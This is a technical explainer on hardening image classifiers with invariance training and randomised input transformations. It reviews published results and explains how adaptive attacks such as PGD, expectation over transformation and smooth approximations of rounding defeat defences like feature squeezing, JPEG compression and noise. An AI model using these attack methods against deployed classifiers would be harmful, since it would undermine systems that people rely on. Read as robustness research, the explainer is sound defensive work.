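# Hardening classifiers with invariance training and changed input transformations at inference

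## What the defence is and what it has to withstand

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "desktop computer". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled photographs. Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels of a cat photograph can cause such a network to return a wrong label, even though a person would still see a cat. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

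One family of defences relies on an attacker's changes to an input being so fine that small alterations can disrupt them. The developer first trains the classifier to give the same answer despite changes that should not matter, such as shifting a picture by a pixel or reducing its number of colour levels. When the classifier is in use, the system alters every incoming picture, either at random or in a way that training did not include, so that an attacker never knows the exact numbers that reach the network. Whether the defence is worth building depends mostly on how much protection remains against an attacker who knows about it and plans for it.

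### What the attacker may do

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. For example, a model might classify a modified photograph of a cat as "desktop computer" even though the photograph looks untouched.

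The distance between the original and altered pictures needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a computer. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is often stated in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Under a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 (on the usual scale from 0 to 255) may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and every other value in the picture may also change by up to 8. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) limits most of its experiments to budgets of 16 or less on the same scale, on the grounds that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

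The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network becomes less confident in $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, and the attacker moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any value outside it to the nearest permitted one. Kurakin and colleagues, who used an early form of the method, set $\alpha$ to one level and took ten steps for a budget of 8.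 The cat's red value of 120 therefore moves up or down one level at a time and stays between 112 and 128. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε, which needs less computation but gives a cruder attack.

PGD owes its standing to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started it from 100,000 random points inside the budget around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also turned the attack into a training method, adversarial training, which looks for the weights that minimise the loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

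$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, that kept an accuracy of 46% against the strongest attacks tried. The result is from 2017, but it gives an idea of the robust accuracy an effective defence can reach, meaning the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack.

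The conjecture about PGD assumes that the attacker can compute a useful gradient, and input transformations can prevent this. With rounding, for example, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. PGD then stalls, even if many adversarial examples exist.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model. For example, they might have downloaded the cat classifier, including its weights, and run PGD on it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, like someone who holds a printed photograph in front of a phone app and watches the label. Kurakin and colleagues did roughly that with a picture of a washing machine. They computed the perturbation on a different network, and the app still misclassified the altered printout.

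An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. If the system rescales each photograph at random, the adaptive attacker looks for a change to the photograph that still fools the classifier after rescaling. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also requires that the attack be built after the defence has been completely specified, and that only the threat model (the agreed limits on the attacker) restrict it. If the defender then patches the system, the patched version faces a new adaptive attack. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data.

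A test can easily be white-box for the network and still hide the defence from the attacker. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018), an influential proposal of this kind, includes what it calls a gray-box setting, in which the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters but does not know that the system transforms its inputs. Good results in that setting show that the defence stops attackers who don't know about it, which is a much weaker claim than robustness. Even an attempted adaptive evaluation can miss attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted such evaluations. NIST now treats evaluation against strong adaptive attacks as a requirement for any proposed mitigation.

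### Two steps that can stand apart

The defence combines invariance training with transforming inputs at inference. Both use nuisance transformations, which are changes to an input that should not affect its correct label. Examples are quantization (rounding pixel values to fewer levels), positional jitter (small random shifts) and JPEG compression.

Invariance training happens before deployment. The developer shows the classifier transformed copies of each training picture with the original label, and may add a consistency loss, a penalty on any difference between the outputs for a picture and for its copy. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, give the ideal result a precise form. A classifier $F$ is invariant under a set of transformations when

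$$F(t(x)) = F(x)$$

for every transformation $t$ in the set and every input $x$. Trained networks reach this only approximately.

With inference-time transformation, the system draws a transformation $t$ each time it classifies a picture $x$. It returns the network's output $F(t(x))$ to the user, so the network never processes $x$ itself. Some systems draw several transformations and combine the outputs.

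Either step can be used without the other. A developer can put JPEG compression in front of an existing network without retraining it. *reWordBench* (2025) uses only the training step and applies it to text. It studies reward models, which score language models' answers and are used in many methods for aligning those models with human preferences. Minor rewordings that should not have affected the ranking sometimes reduced leading reward models' accuracy to well below chance. The proposed remedy is to train reward models to give paraphrases similar scores.

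When a defence both trains for invariance and transforms inputs at inference, the reason for the training is often more practical than the theory suggests. A network that has never seen heavily processed images misclassifies many of them, even without an attack. Gao and colleagues observe that existing defences mostly train on transformed data to recover this lost accuracy. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* found that its two best transformations were most effective when the network had trained on transformed images. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) links the two steps more closely. The network classifies a fixed set of crops of each image (nine for handwritten digits), the system averages the outputs, and the network is trained against attacks on all the crops at once.

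Versions of the idea have recurred in computer vision since 2016. It now also appears in writing on AI alignment, in work on reward models and in discussion of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution defence, which Fort has presented as practice for the larger problem of alignment.

### The cat and the zoom

Much of the idea's appeal comes from how easily a small transformation can stop an ordinary adversarial picture from fooling a classifier. In July 2017 OpenAI published a photograph of a cat with a perturbation that made Inception v3, a widely used classifier, label it "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002, which adds about 0.6 pixels to a width of 300, made "tabby cat" the more probable label again.

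According to Boing Boing's *Techniques for reliably fooling AI machine-vision classifiers* (2017), the researchers offered the example in response to a claim that self-driving cars would be hard to fool because their cameras capture objects at many scales and angles. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) had supported that claim, reporting that changing the distance between camera and object severely disrupted most attacks.

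A moving camera can undo an attack by accident, which suggests that a defender should be able to do so deliberately. However, OpenAI's researchers then made a version of the cat image that stayed adversarial at every scale they wanted.

### The reasoning in four premises

The case for the defence needs all of the following to be true.

1. The transformations do not affect the correct label (see "Choosing the transformations").
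2. Adversarial perturbations depend on detail that the transformations disturb (see "Choosing the transformations" for ordinary attacks and "What adaptive attacks have found" for attacks built to survive).
3. An attacker cannot use such detail to steer a model that has learned to ignore it (see "Training the classifier to ignore the transformations").
4. An attacker cannot prepare for a transformation that the system has not yet drawn (see "Testing the defence with an adaptive attack").

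A one-pixel shift preserves an image's label, but other simple transformations may not. Rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn makes it a 9, and a shift in colour can matter a great deal when a classifier sorts ripe fruit from unripe. A model can also learn to ignore changes that should affect its answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) is about this danger in models hardened against small perturbations.

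Kurakin and colleagues tested how fragile adversarial perturbations are by printing adversarial pictures and photographing the printouts with a phone. They expected this to hurt any attack that relied on "fine co-adaptation of exact pixel values". Their "destruction rate" is the share of successful attacks that the process undid, counting only pictures that the network had classified correctly before the attack. With a perturbation budget of 16 levels, the rate was 12.5% for one-step attacks, 40.4% for basic iterative ones and 72.2% for an iterative variant that aims for the least likely class. Each figure comes from only 102 pictures, but the order makes sense, since repeated small steps find subtler perturbations, which photographing destroys more easily.

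In their tests of software transformations on 1,000 pictures, the effect depended heavily on the transformation. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. No transformation undid them all. The attacks were not designed to survive transformations, and an attacker could change that, so the results support the premise only for attacks used without such changes.

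The premise about training has a gap, because the transformations used in training cover very few of the changes an attacker can make. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting it by up to two pixels in each direction gives 25 versions, and a developer can train on all of them. An attacker who may raise or lower each value by one level, or leave it alone, has $3^{150{,}528}$ pictures to choose from. Robustness within a budget is a kind of invariance, since the output must stay nearly the same for all inputs within ε of each other. Training on a few transformations secures this invariance only for the pairs of pictures that those transformations connect. The hope is that it generalises to the rest, but results with random noise give some reason for doubt. Kurakin and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks misclassified adversarial pictures far more often than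 noisy ones, even when the noise was much larger. A network can withstand nearly every small change and still fail on a few, and PGD searches for those few.

The premise about unpredictable draws has a weaker form, that randomness makes adversarial inputs harder to find, which Gao and colleagues call "a common belief". The attacker can't predict the next draw, but in a white-box setting they know the distribution it comes from, and a perturbation that works on most draws is good enough. OpenAI's researchers made their second cat by optimising against a classifier that randomly rescaled its input. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed this approach into a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). They used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied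 viewpoints.

Training for invariance is also in tension with relying on an unpredictable draw. If the training succeeds completely, $F(t(x))$ equals $F(x)$ for every transformation $t$ the system might draw. The draw then has no effect on the answer, and an attacker can ignore it and attack $F$ directly. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that any protection from the random step must come from invariance the model has failed to learn, an argument discussed in full in "Checking whether the protection comes from missing invariance". A defender might try to avoid this problem by transforming inputs differently at inference than in training, at some risk to accuracy on unattacked images.

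## Choosing the transformations

The main nuisance transformations are rounding to fewer colour levels, JPEG compression, small shifts and rescalings, colour jitter and added noise. A transformation that removes more of an attacker's perturbation usually removes more of the picture too, which makes it harder to preserve the label.

### Testing that the label survives

The direct test of whether a transformation preserves labels is to apply it to pictures from every class, show the results to people who have not seen the originals, and count how often they give the original label. The count should be separate for each class, since an average over ten digits can hide that a rotation makes people confuse 6 and 9. The test should also include the strongest setting the system might draw.

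An existing network's accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. It can fall because the network has never processed such pictures, even if people recognise them easily. It can also stay high when the transformation destroys information that matters, if classifying the ordinary test pictures doesn't require that information.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues) gives an example of the second problem using MNIST, a standard set of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Nearly all the pixels are close to black or white, so rounding each one to black (0) or white (1) hardly affects accuracy. Rounding also removes most perturbations smaller than 0.5, which makes the classifier look very robust. However, someone can draw extra strokes on a 1 in a grey just below the rounding threshold, so that a person sees a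 4 but the rounded picture is still the original 1. Because the two pictures are identical after rounding, no classifier that receives the rounded picture can label both correctly.

Jacobsen and colleagues call an input an invariance-based adversarial example when its correct label has changed but the classifier's answer has not. A test for nuisance transformations should therefore include deliberately searching for pictures from different classes that become identical once transformed. Rounding to eight colour levels, for instance, is usually harmless in holiday photographs. But it has roughly a 73% chance of erasing a shadow that is ten levels darker than its surroundings on a 0–255 scale, and on a medical scan the diagnosis could depend on that shadow.

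The same danger can arise in training. For each MNIST digit, Jacobsen and colleagues found the closest match among slightly rotated, shifted or resized pictures of other digits, and copied some of the differences into it. They asked 40 people to label a mixture of altered and untouched digits. When the alteration could change every pixel by up to 0.3, people's labels changed in 21% of cases. When it could change only a few pixels (about 26 of 784 on average) but by any amount, they changed in 55%.

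They then ran several classifiers on the successful alterations of a few pixels. An ordinary network agreed with the people's new label on 54% of them, and a network hardened against changes to a few pixels agreed on 38%. Another hardened model agreed on 58%, and its variant that works on black-and-white pixels on 47%. This is some evidence, though mixed, that hardening can produce too much invariance. On the pictures altered by up to 0.3 per pixel, the ordinary network was wrong every time, so the hardened ones could not do worse. A limit of 0.3 is also about 77 levels out of 255, far more than the 8 that is common for colour photographs.

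Measuring the distance between the original and changed images can't replace asking people whether the content has changed. In a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, Jacobsen and colleagues removed a tennis ball with a change of Euclidean size 23.2. An imperceptible perturbation spread over the same photograph was slightly larger, at 24.3.

### What rounding does to a perturbation

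Rounding to three bits per colour maps each value on the 0–255 scale to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels: 0, 36, 73, 109, 146, 182, 219 and 255. The levels are Δ = 255/7, or about 36.4, apart. A perturbation changes the rounded value only if it moves the input across the midpoint between two adjacent levels.

Suppose an attacker raises every value in the cat photograph by 8. A value of 100 becomes 108, and both round to 109. The red value of 120 also rounds to 109, but the attacker raises it to 128. That is just past the threshold at 127.5, so it rounds to 146.

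If the picture's values are spread uniformly, about 8/36.4 = 22% of them lie close enough below a threshold to cross it. The remaining 78% stay as they were. Each value that crosses moves by a whole step, so the average shift is

$$0.78 \times 0 + 0.22 \times 36.4 \approx 8.$$

Rounding has concentrated the perturbation in fewer pixels without reducing its total. A linear model scores a picture by a weighted sum of its pixel values. If the weights are unrelated to which pixels lie near rounding thresholds, the perturbation has the same average effect on the score as it had before rounding.

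An attacker who knows the thresholds can alter only the values that can cross one, and move each just far enough to cross, which takes about 4 levels on average. This has the same total effect while altering roughly a fifth of the values, so the attacked picture looks cleaner. Each altered value has changed by 36 levels by the time it reaches the network, more than four times the budget.

This argument relies heavily on the assumption that pixel values are spread uniformly. The assumption fails badly for MNIST, where most values lie far from the threshold, so rounding does erase small perturbations. Consistent with this, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, concluded from experiments and a theoretical analysis that rounding pixels works on MNIST but breaks on ImageNet under strong white-box attacks. They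 think it unlikely to work on "all but the simplest" datasets.

The best-known defence of this kind is feature squeezing (Xu, Evans and Qi, *Feature Squeezing*, 2017). It reduces the number of colour levels in the picture and, separately, smooths the picture with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Reducing the colour levels is meant to remove small changes to many pixels, while the filter is meant to remove large changes to a few. The system classifies the original and the squeezed versions and compares the probabilities the network assigns to each class. If they differ by more than a threshold, the system rejects the picture as adversarial.

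Xu and colleagues tested squeezing against eleven attacks run without knowledge of the defence. They detected 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false alarms. They left robustness against adaptive attackers largely to future work, though they expected squeezing to make adaptive attacks considerably harder. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they acknowledged that squeezing alone was not a reliable defence, so they concentrated on detection.

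He, Wei and colleagues (2017) supplied the adaptive attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Their method searches for a picture close to the original that the network misclassifies. After each step, they rounded the current picture and checked whether the rounded version also fooled the network. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful picture closest to the original. The attack succeeded against rounding to eight levels on every picture that the network had originally classified correctly, in a sample of up to 100 from CIFAR-10.

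Rounding did force the attack to make larger changes. The average Euclidean size of the perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, rose from 0.214 without the defence to 0.945 with it. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, this is like changing each value by about four levels instead of about one. The perturbation is still imperceptible, according to He and colleagues. Their attack did not specifically look for values near thresholds, so a better attack might need smaller changes. The median filter did not force larger changes. The average size on CIFAR-10 was 0.205, slightly below the undefended figure. The combined detector was not much stronger than rounding alone.

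In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) defeated the detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running existing attacks at stronger settings, with little visible distortion.

A more recent variant moves the rounding inside the network. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, took adversarially trained networks and rounded down the outputs of one layer. They contrast this with rounding the input, including thermometer encoding (covered in "What adaptive attacks have found"), whose gains came only from hidden gradients.

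The headline improvement from rounding depends on the attack. For a ResNet18 trained and attacked with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy without rounding was 48.77%. Rounding after the first convolution raised it to 51.0% when the attacker prepared the images on the unrounded network. When the attacker used BPDA, which replaces the rounding with a smooth stand-in, accuracy was 48.74%, so the gain disappeared. Rounding after a later block gave 49.56% and 49.58% under the two attacks, respectively. That may be a real improvement, but it is under one percentage point, and adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the robustness.

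### Adding noise before rounding

An attacker benefits from knowing where the thresholds are, so a natural response is to add random jitter to each pixel value before rounding. The cat's red value then sometimes rounds to 109 and sometimes to 146, and the attacker can't predict which.

Unfortunately for the defender, the average gives the original value back. Let $u$ be jitter drawn uniformly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and let $Q$ be the rounding. Write the pixel value as $x = k\Delta + r$, where $k\Delta$ is the level at or just below it and $r$ is the remainder. The jittered value rounds up to $(k+1)\Delta$ with probability $r/\Delta$ and otherwise to $k\Delta$, so

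$$\mathbb{E}[Q(x+u)] = k\Delta\left(1-\frac{r}{\Delta}\right) + (k+1)\Delta\cdot\frac{r}{\Delta} = k\Delta + r = x.$$

The red value of 120 rounds to 146 about 29% of the time, and the rounded result averages 120. After the attacker raises the value to 128, it rounds to 146 about 51% of the time, and the result averages 128. The calculation needs a level on each side of the value, so it can fail near the ends of the range if a scheme's outermost levels are inside the range.

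For a linear model, the average output over many draws therefore equals the output for the unrounded picture, including the perturbation. Jitter stops the attacker from aiming at thresholds, but it lets the original perturbation through. Neural networks are not linear, so averaging their outputs may not restore the perturbation's full effect, and any remaining protection must come from this nonlinearity.

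Noise without rounding has a similar weakness, because it adds to the perturbation without removing any of it. Even large noise can have less effect than a small perturbation, because the perturbation's effects add up across pixels while those of the noise mostly cancel. Take a linear model with weights of equal size and a picture with 150,528 values. An attacker who moves each value by one level in the harmful direction changes the sum by 150,528 units. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 32 levels changes it by only about 32 × √150,528, or 12,400 units. The perturbation has about twelve times the effect of the noise, even though a person would easily see the noise and wouldn't see the perturbation.

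*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) is the most careful attempt to combine noise with rounding. The system picks a few colours from the picture, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, and replaces each noisy pixel with the nearest of those colours. A pixel close to one of the colours is nearly always replaced by that colour, with or without a small perturbation. Choosing colours to suit each picture is a way to keep pixel values far from the rounding thresholds, as they are in MNIST.

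The defence comes with a proof, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the randomly transformed clean picture and $\tilde{x}'$ the transformed adversarial one. If the two distributions are close, no classifier can treat them very differently. Define the margin as the probability that the classifier returns the correct label for a random draw, minus the highest probability of any wrong label. Then

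$$\mathrm{margin}(\tilde{x}') \ge \mathrm{margin}(\tilde{x}) - \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{x}\,\|\,\tilde{x}')}.$$

As long as the divergence is below half the square of the clean margin, the correct label stays the most likely one, and a majority vote over enough draws recovers it. (The paper's formal proposition prints this condition with the inequality reversed, but the derivation before it gives the version here.)

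For Gaussian noise alone, the divergence is at most $N\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2$, where $N$ is the number of values in the picture, ε the budget and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For randomised discretization the bound is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{x}\,\|\,\tilde{x}') \le \frac{sq\varepsilon^2}{2\tau^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sup_{\delta_i\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^q} \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(r(x_i|c)\,\|\,r(x_i+\delta_i|c)\big)\Big].$$

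The first term covers the attacker's influence on the choice of colours. The system draws these colours from $s$ sampled pixels with $q$ channels each, after adding noise of size τ. The second term adds up the attacker's influence on each of the $n$ pixels, where $r(x_i|c)$ is the colour that pixel $i$ randomly receives from the chosen set $c$. A pixel near one of the chosen colours adds almost nothing to this sum.

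The sum grows with the size of the picture, which makes the guarantee harder to obtain. With 150,528 values, σ = 32 and a budget of one level, the bound for noise alone is about 73, but the guarantee requires a bound below 0.5 even for a classifier that is always right on clean pictures. Zhang and Liang found that discretization cut the bound on ImageNet to about a third, but the guarantee was still useful only for budgets below 0.1 of a level.

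The evidence for the defence on photographs is therefore experimental. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, an undefended network was 16.0% accurate under an attack budget of one level and 2.3% accurate under a budget of four. Rounding to two bits per colour gave 20.4% and 3.4%, Gaussian noise alone 57.3% and 11.4%, and randomised discretization 56.0% and 29.4%. At a budget of four, a related version with smoothed rounding was 30.5% accurate with colours chosen for each picture and 15.9% accurate with eight fixed colours. Zhang and Liang report that the defence also lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures, from 97.1% to 88.6%.

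Their attack adapted to the defence by averaging 100 random gradients at each step and replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation. But they ran PGD for only ten steps, and they optimised the pictures used against randomised discretization to fool the approximation. A longer attack, or one with a better approximation, might reduce accuracy further. The budgets of one to four levels are also well below 8. The results are reasonable evidence that picture-specific colours are better than fixed ones, but the accuracy figures are best read as upper limits.

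### JPEG compression

JPEG also works by rounding. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern rather than the pixel values, using larger steps for finer patterns. In most photographs, the amounts of the finest patterns are close to zero, so, like the pixels of an MNIST digit, they are far from a rounding threshold. JPEG should therefore erase a small, fine perturbation but let a larger one through.

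Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found roughly this pattern when they attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, with the fast gradient sign method and then compressed the attacked pictures at quality 75. Accuracy on the clean pictures was 58%.

| Budget (levels out of 255) | Accuracy under attack | After JPEG compression |
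|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Dziugaite and colleagues also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have helped. For each attacked picture, they shuffled the changes that JPEG had made randomly among the pixels and added them back. At a budget of one level, accuracy fell to 7%, so the recovery depended on which changes JPEG made and where. They suggest that compression moves a picture back towards the set of natural JPEG images, but say that they don't know why it works. JPEG failed at the larger budgets even though the attack took a single step and ignored the compression. Later systems such as SHIELD (see "Transforming inputs at inference, and differently from training") vary the compression at random.

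JPEG also removes many very small perturbations because it ends by rounding to whole numbers. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tested perturbations of a quarter of a level, which usually vanish when software stores a picture as whole numbers. These still reduced the performance of every network tested by at least 9%. Unless testers round the attacked pictures to whole numbers before applying a defence, they may credit it with stopping attacks that an ordinary image file would have stopped.

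### Moving and recolouring the picture

Shifting an image by one pixel moves the perturbation too, at full strength, so random shifts can help only if the network responds differently to the perturbation in its new position. Rescaling does a little more because it blends neighbouring pixels, which can cancel changes that alternate between them.

Arnab and colleagues tested how scale affects attacks on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. They scored networks by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Under an iterative attack with a budget of 8, computed at full resolution, the network kept 15.5% of its normal IoU at full resolution and 96.9% at half resolution. When the attack was computed at three scales together, the network kept between 16.8% and 20.4% at each scale.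 Rescaling the input is therefore a strong defence against an attacker who has not anticipated it, but a very weak one against an attacker who has.

Changing the brightness adds the same amount to every pixel and leaves the perturbation intact, which explains why Kurakin and colleagues found it so ineffective. Arnab and colleagues instead jittered each pixel separately, by up to 30 units in a colour space based on hue, saturation and brightness (HSV), so the change acts more like noise. They compared this with JPEG compression of random quality, blur of random width, and conversion to greyscale with random weights for the three colours. On clean pictures, none of these changed the IoU by more than about 2%.

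They then attacked the same network on Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, with a budget of 8. The adaptive attack averaged the gradient over ten random draws of the transformation. The table shows the remaining IoU in per cent.

| Transformation before the network | Attack ignores transformations | Attack prepared for this one | Attack prepared for random greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | – | 24.4 |
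| JPEG | 47.7 | 19.7 | 17.4 |
| Blur | 43.5 | 18.4 | 22.4 |
| HSV jitter | 33.5 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| Greyscale | 25.2 | 13.6 | 13.6 |

HSV jitter more than doubled the IoU under the ordinary attack, from 15.5 to 33.5. Against an attacker who prepared for the jitter, the IoU was 15.7, so it gave essentially no protection. JPEG and blur kept a gain of a few points. Arnab and colleagues conclude that JPEG has no special ability to restore natural images and is one of many transformations to which networks are not invariant. In the shuffled control of Dziugaite and colleagues, an equally large random disturbance did not help OverFeat, which suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

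The last column matters for a defender who hopes to keep the transformation secret. Attacks prepared for greyscale worked nearly as well against HSV jitter and blur as attacks built for those transformations. Against JPEG they worked better than the attack built for JPEG, probably because that attack computed its gradients as if compression left the picture unchanged. Secrecy did help when the attacker guessed badly. An attack prepared for JPEG left an IoU of 50.0 when the system used greyscale. However, an attacker who can prepare for several transformations need not rely on one guess.

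## Training the classifier to ignore the transformations

To train the network to ignore the chosen transformations, the developer can alter copies of each training picture at random or search for the altered copy that the network handles worst. Searching takes more computation but usually gives much more protection. The developer can then train the network to match its output for the copy to either the correct label or its output for the original.

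### Training on random copies

Random augmentation is the simplest method. At each step, the developer draws a transformation $t$ at random and trains the network on the transformed picture with the original label:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\theta, t(x), y)\big]$$

Training the classifier to ignore the transformations requires almost nothing extra, but it can lower accuracy on unaltered pictures because the same weights must also fit distorted ones. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) had this problem with a network that ranks pictures by similarity. Its ranking score fell from 7,312 to 6,300 when they trained it with noise of standard deviation 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and to 5,065 with noise of 0.2.

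Their alternative, stability training, uses the correct label only for the original picture $x$. The altered copy $x'$ enters through a consistency loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output, $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that difference in the loss. For classifiers, Zheng and colleagues describe $D$ as the KL divergence between the two sets of class probabilities, but the formula they print is the cross-entropy, which also rewards confident answers on the original. The term for the correct label is essential because a network that gave every picture the same output would have no consistency loss.

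Zheng and colleagues made the copies by adding Gaussian noise, hoping it would stand in for many other distortions. Stability training with these copies raised an Inception network's accuracy on ImageNet pictures with heavy JPEG compression (quality 10) from 61.1% to 67.9%. Accuracy on the original pictures hardly changed, from 77.8% to 77.9%. They did not test the network on adversarial examples.

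Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared data augmentation with stability training on 200 ImageNet classes in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*. Even the best network trained with resized pictures as augmentation did nearly 10% worse on JPEG-compressed pictures than a network trained without augmentation. Stability training on the same resized pictures did not cause this drop. For rotations, where neither picture is obviously the undistorted one, they averaged the KL divergence in both directions, which made the networks more robust to rotation.

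In their experiments, stability training with noise also helped against other noise-like distortions, including JPEG compression, but training on noise-like distortions brought no noticeable improvement on rotated or shifted pictures. A developer therefore can't assume that a network trained to ignore one kind of change will ignore a very different kind.

Stability training with Gaussian noise also improved accuracy under the fast gradient sign method. This is weak evidence of robustness, since the attack takes a single step, and Laermann and colleagues acknowledge that limitation. They also chose their best networks at an attack strength of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour level, which ordinary image files would usually round away. (Training on noisy copies has a separate use in randomised smoothing, covered in "Using noise to obtain a guarantee".)

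### Why random changes do not cover chosen ones

A consistency loss on random copies measures how far the output moves on average, whereas an attacker looks for the change that moves it furthest. In a linear classifier, as in the earlier comparison of noise with a one-level perturbation, the effects of noise mostly cancel across pixels. If the score is $w \cdot x$ and $x$ has $d$ values, a perturbation of Euclidean length $r$ in the direction of the weights changes the score by $r\lVert w\rVert$, but one in a random direction typically changes it by only

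$$\frac{r\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. Random noise must therefore be about 55 times as long as the attacker's perturbation to move the score as far.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose that the developer tolerates a probability $p$ that noise changes the answer. The theorem compares the largest noise that meets this limit with the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, averaging each over pictures. Their ratio is at least

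$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/p)}}$$

and at most another constant times $\sqrt{d}$. For CIFAR-10 and a tolerance of 5%, the lower bound is about 20. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, obtains the same growth with $\sqrt{d}$ for Gaussian noise when the classifier's weights are random. Fawzi (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers, as long as the boundaries between their classes do not curve too sharply.

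An attacker can benefit without full control of the picture. If they can use any combination of $m$ random, independent directions in an input space of $d$ dimensions, they can fool a linear classifier with a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. With 100 directions out of 3,072, that is about 5.5 times as long, compared with 55 times for random noise.

The same arithmetic shows what a consistency loss on noisy copies does. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each value, the squared change in a linear score averages $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$. Penalising that change is the same as penalising large weights, which developers already do routinely with weight decay. The penalty applies equally to every direction and does not target the attacker's. Neural networks behave in much the same way when the noise is small, with the gradient of the score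 in place of $w$.

The penalty can still be useful. If training could reduce it to zero for small noise in every direction, the output would be constant around each picture, and an attacker's small perturbations would have no effect either. In practice some sensitivity always remains, and an attacker can use it to change the output far more than random noise of the same size does. Suppose a linear classifier scores the correct class 100 points above the next one, and moving every value up or down by 8 levels at random typically changes this lead by 3 points. If the weights are of similar size, an attacker who chooses the direction of each change can reduce the lead by about 55 × 3 = 165 points, which is enough to cause a wrong answer. To keep the correct label, training would have to reduce the typical effect of the noise to below 1.8 points. A very strong penalty might achieve this while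 lowering ordinary accuracy somewhat.

### Consistency across bit planes

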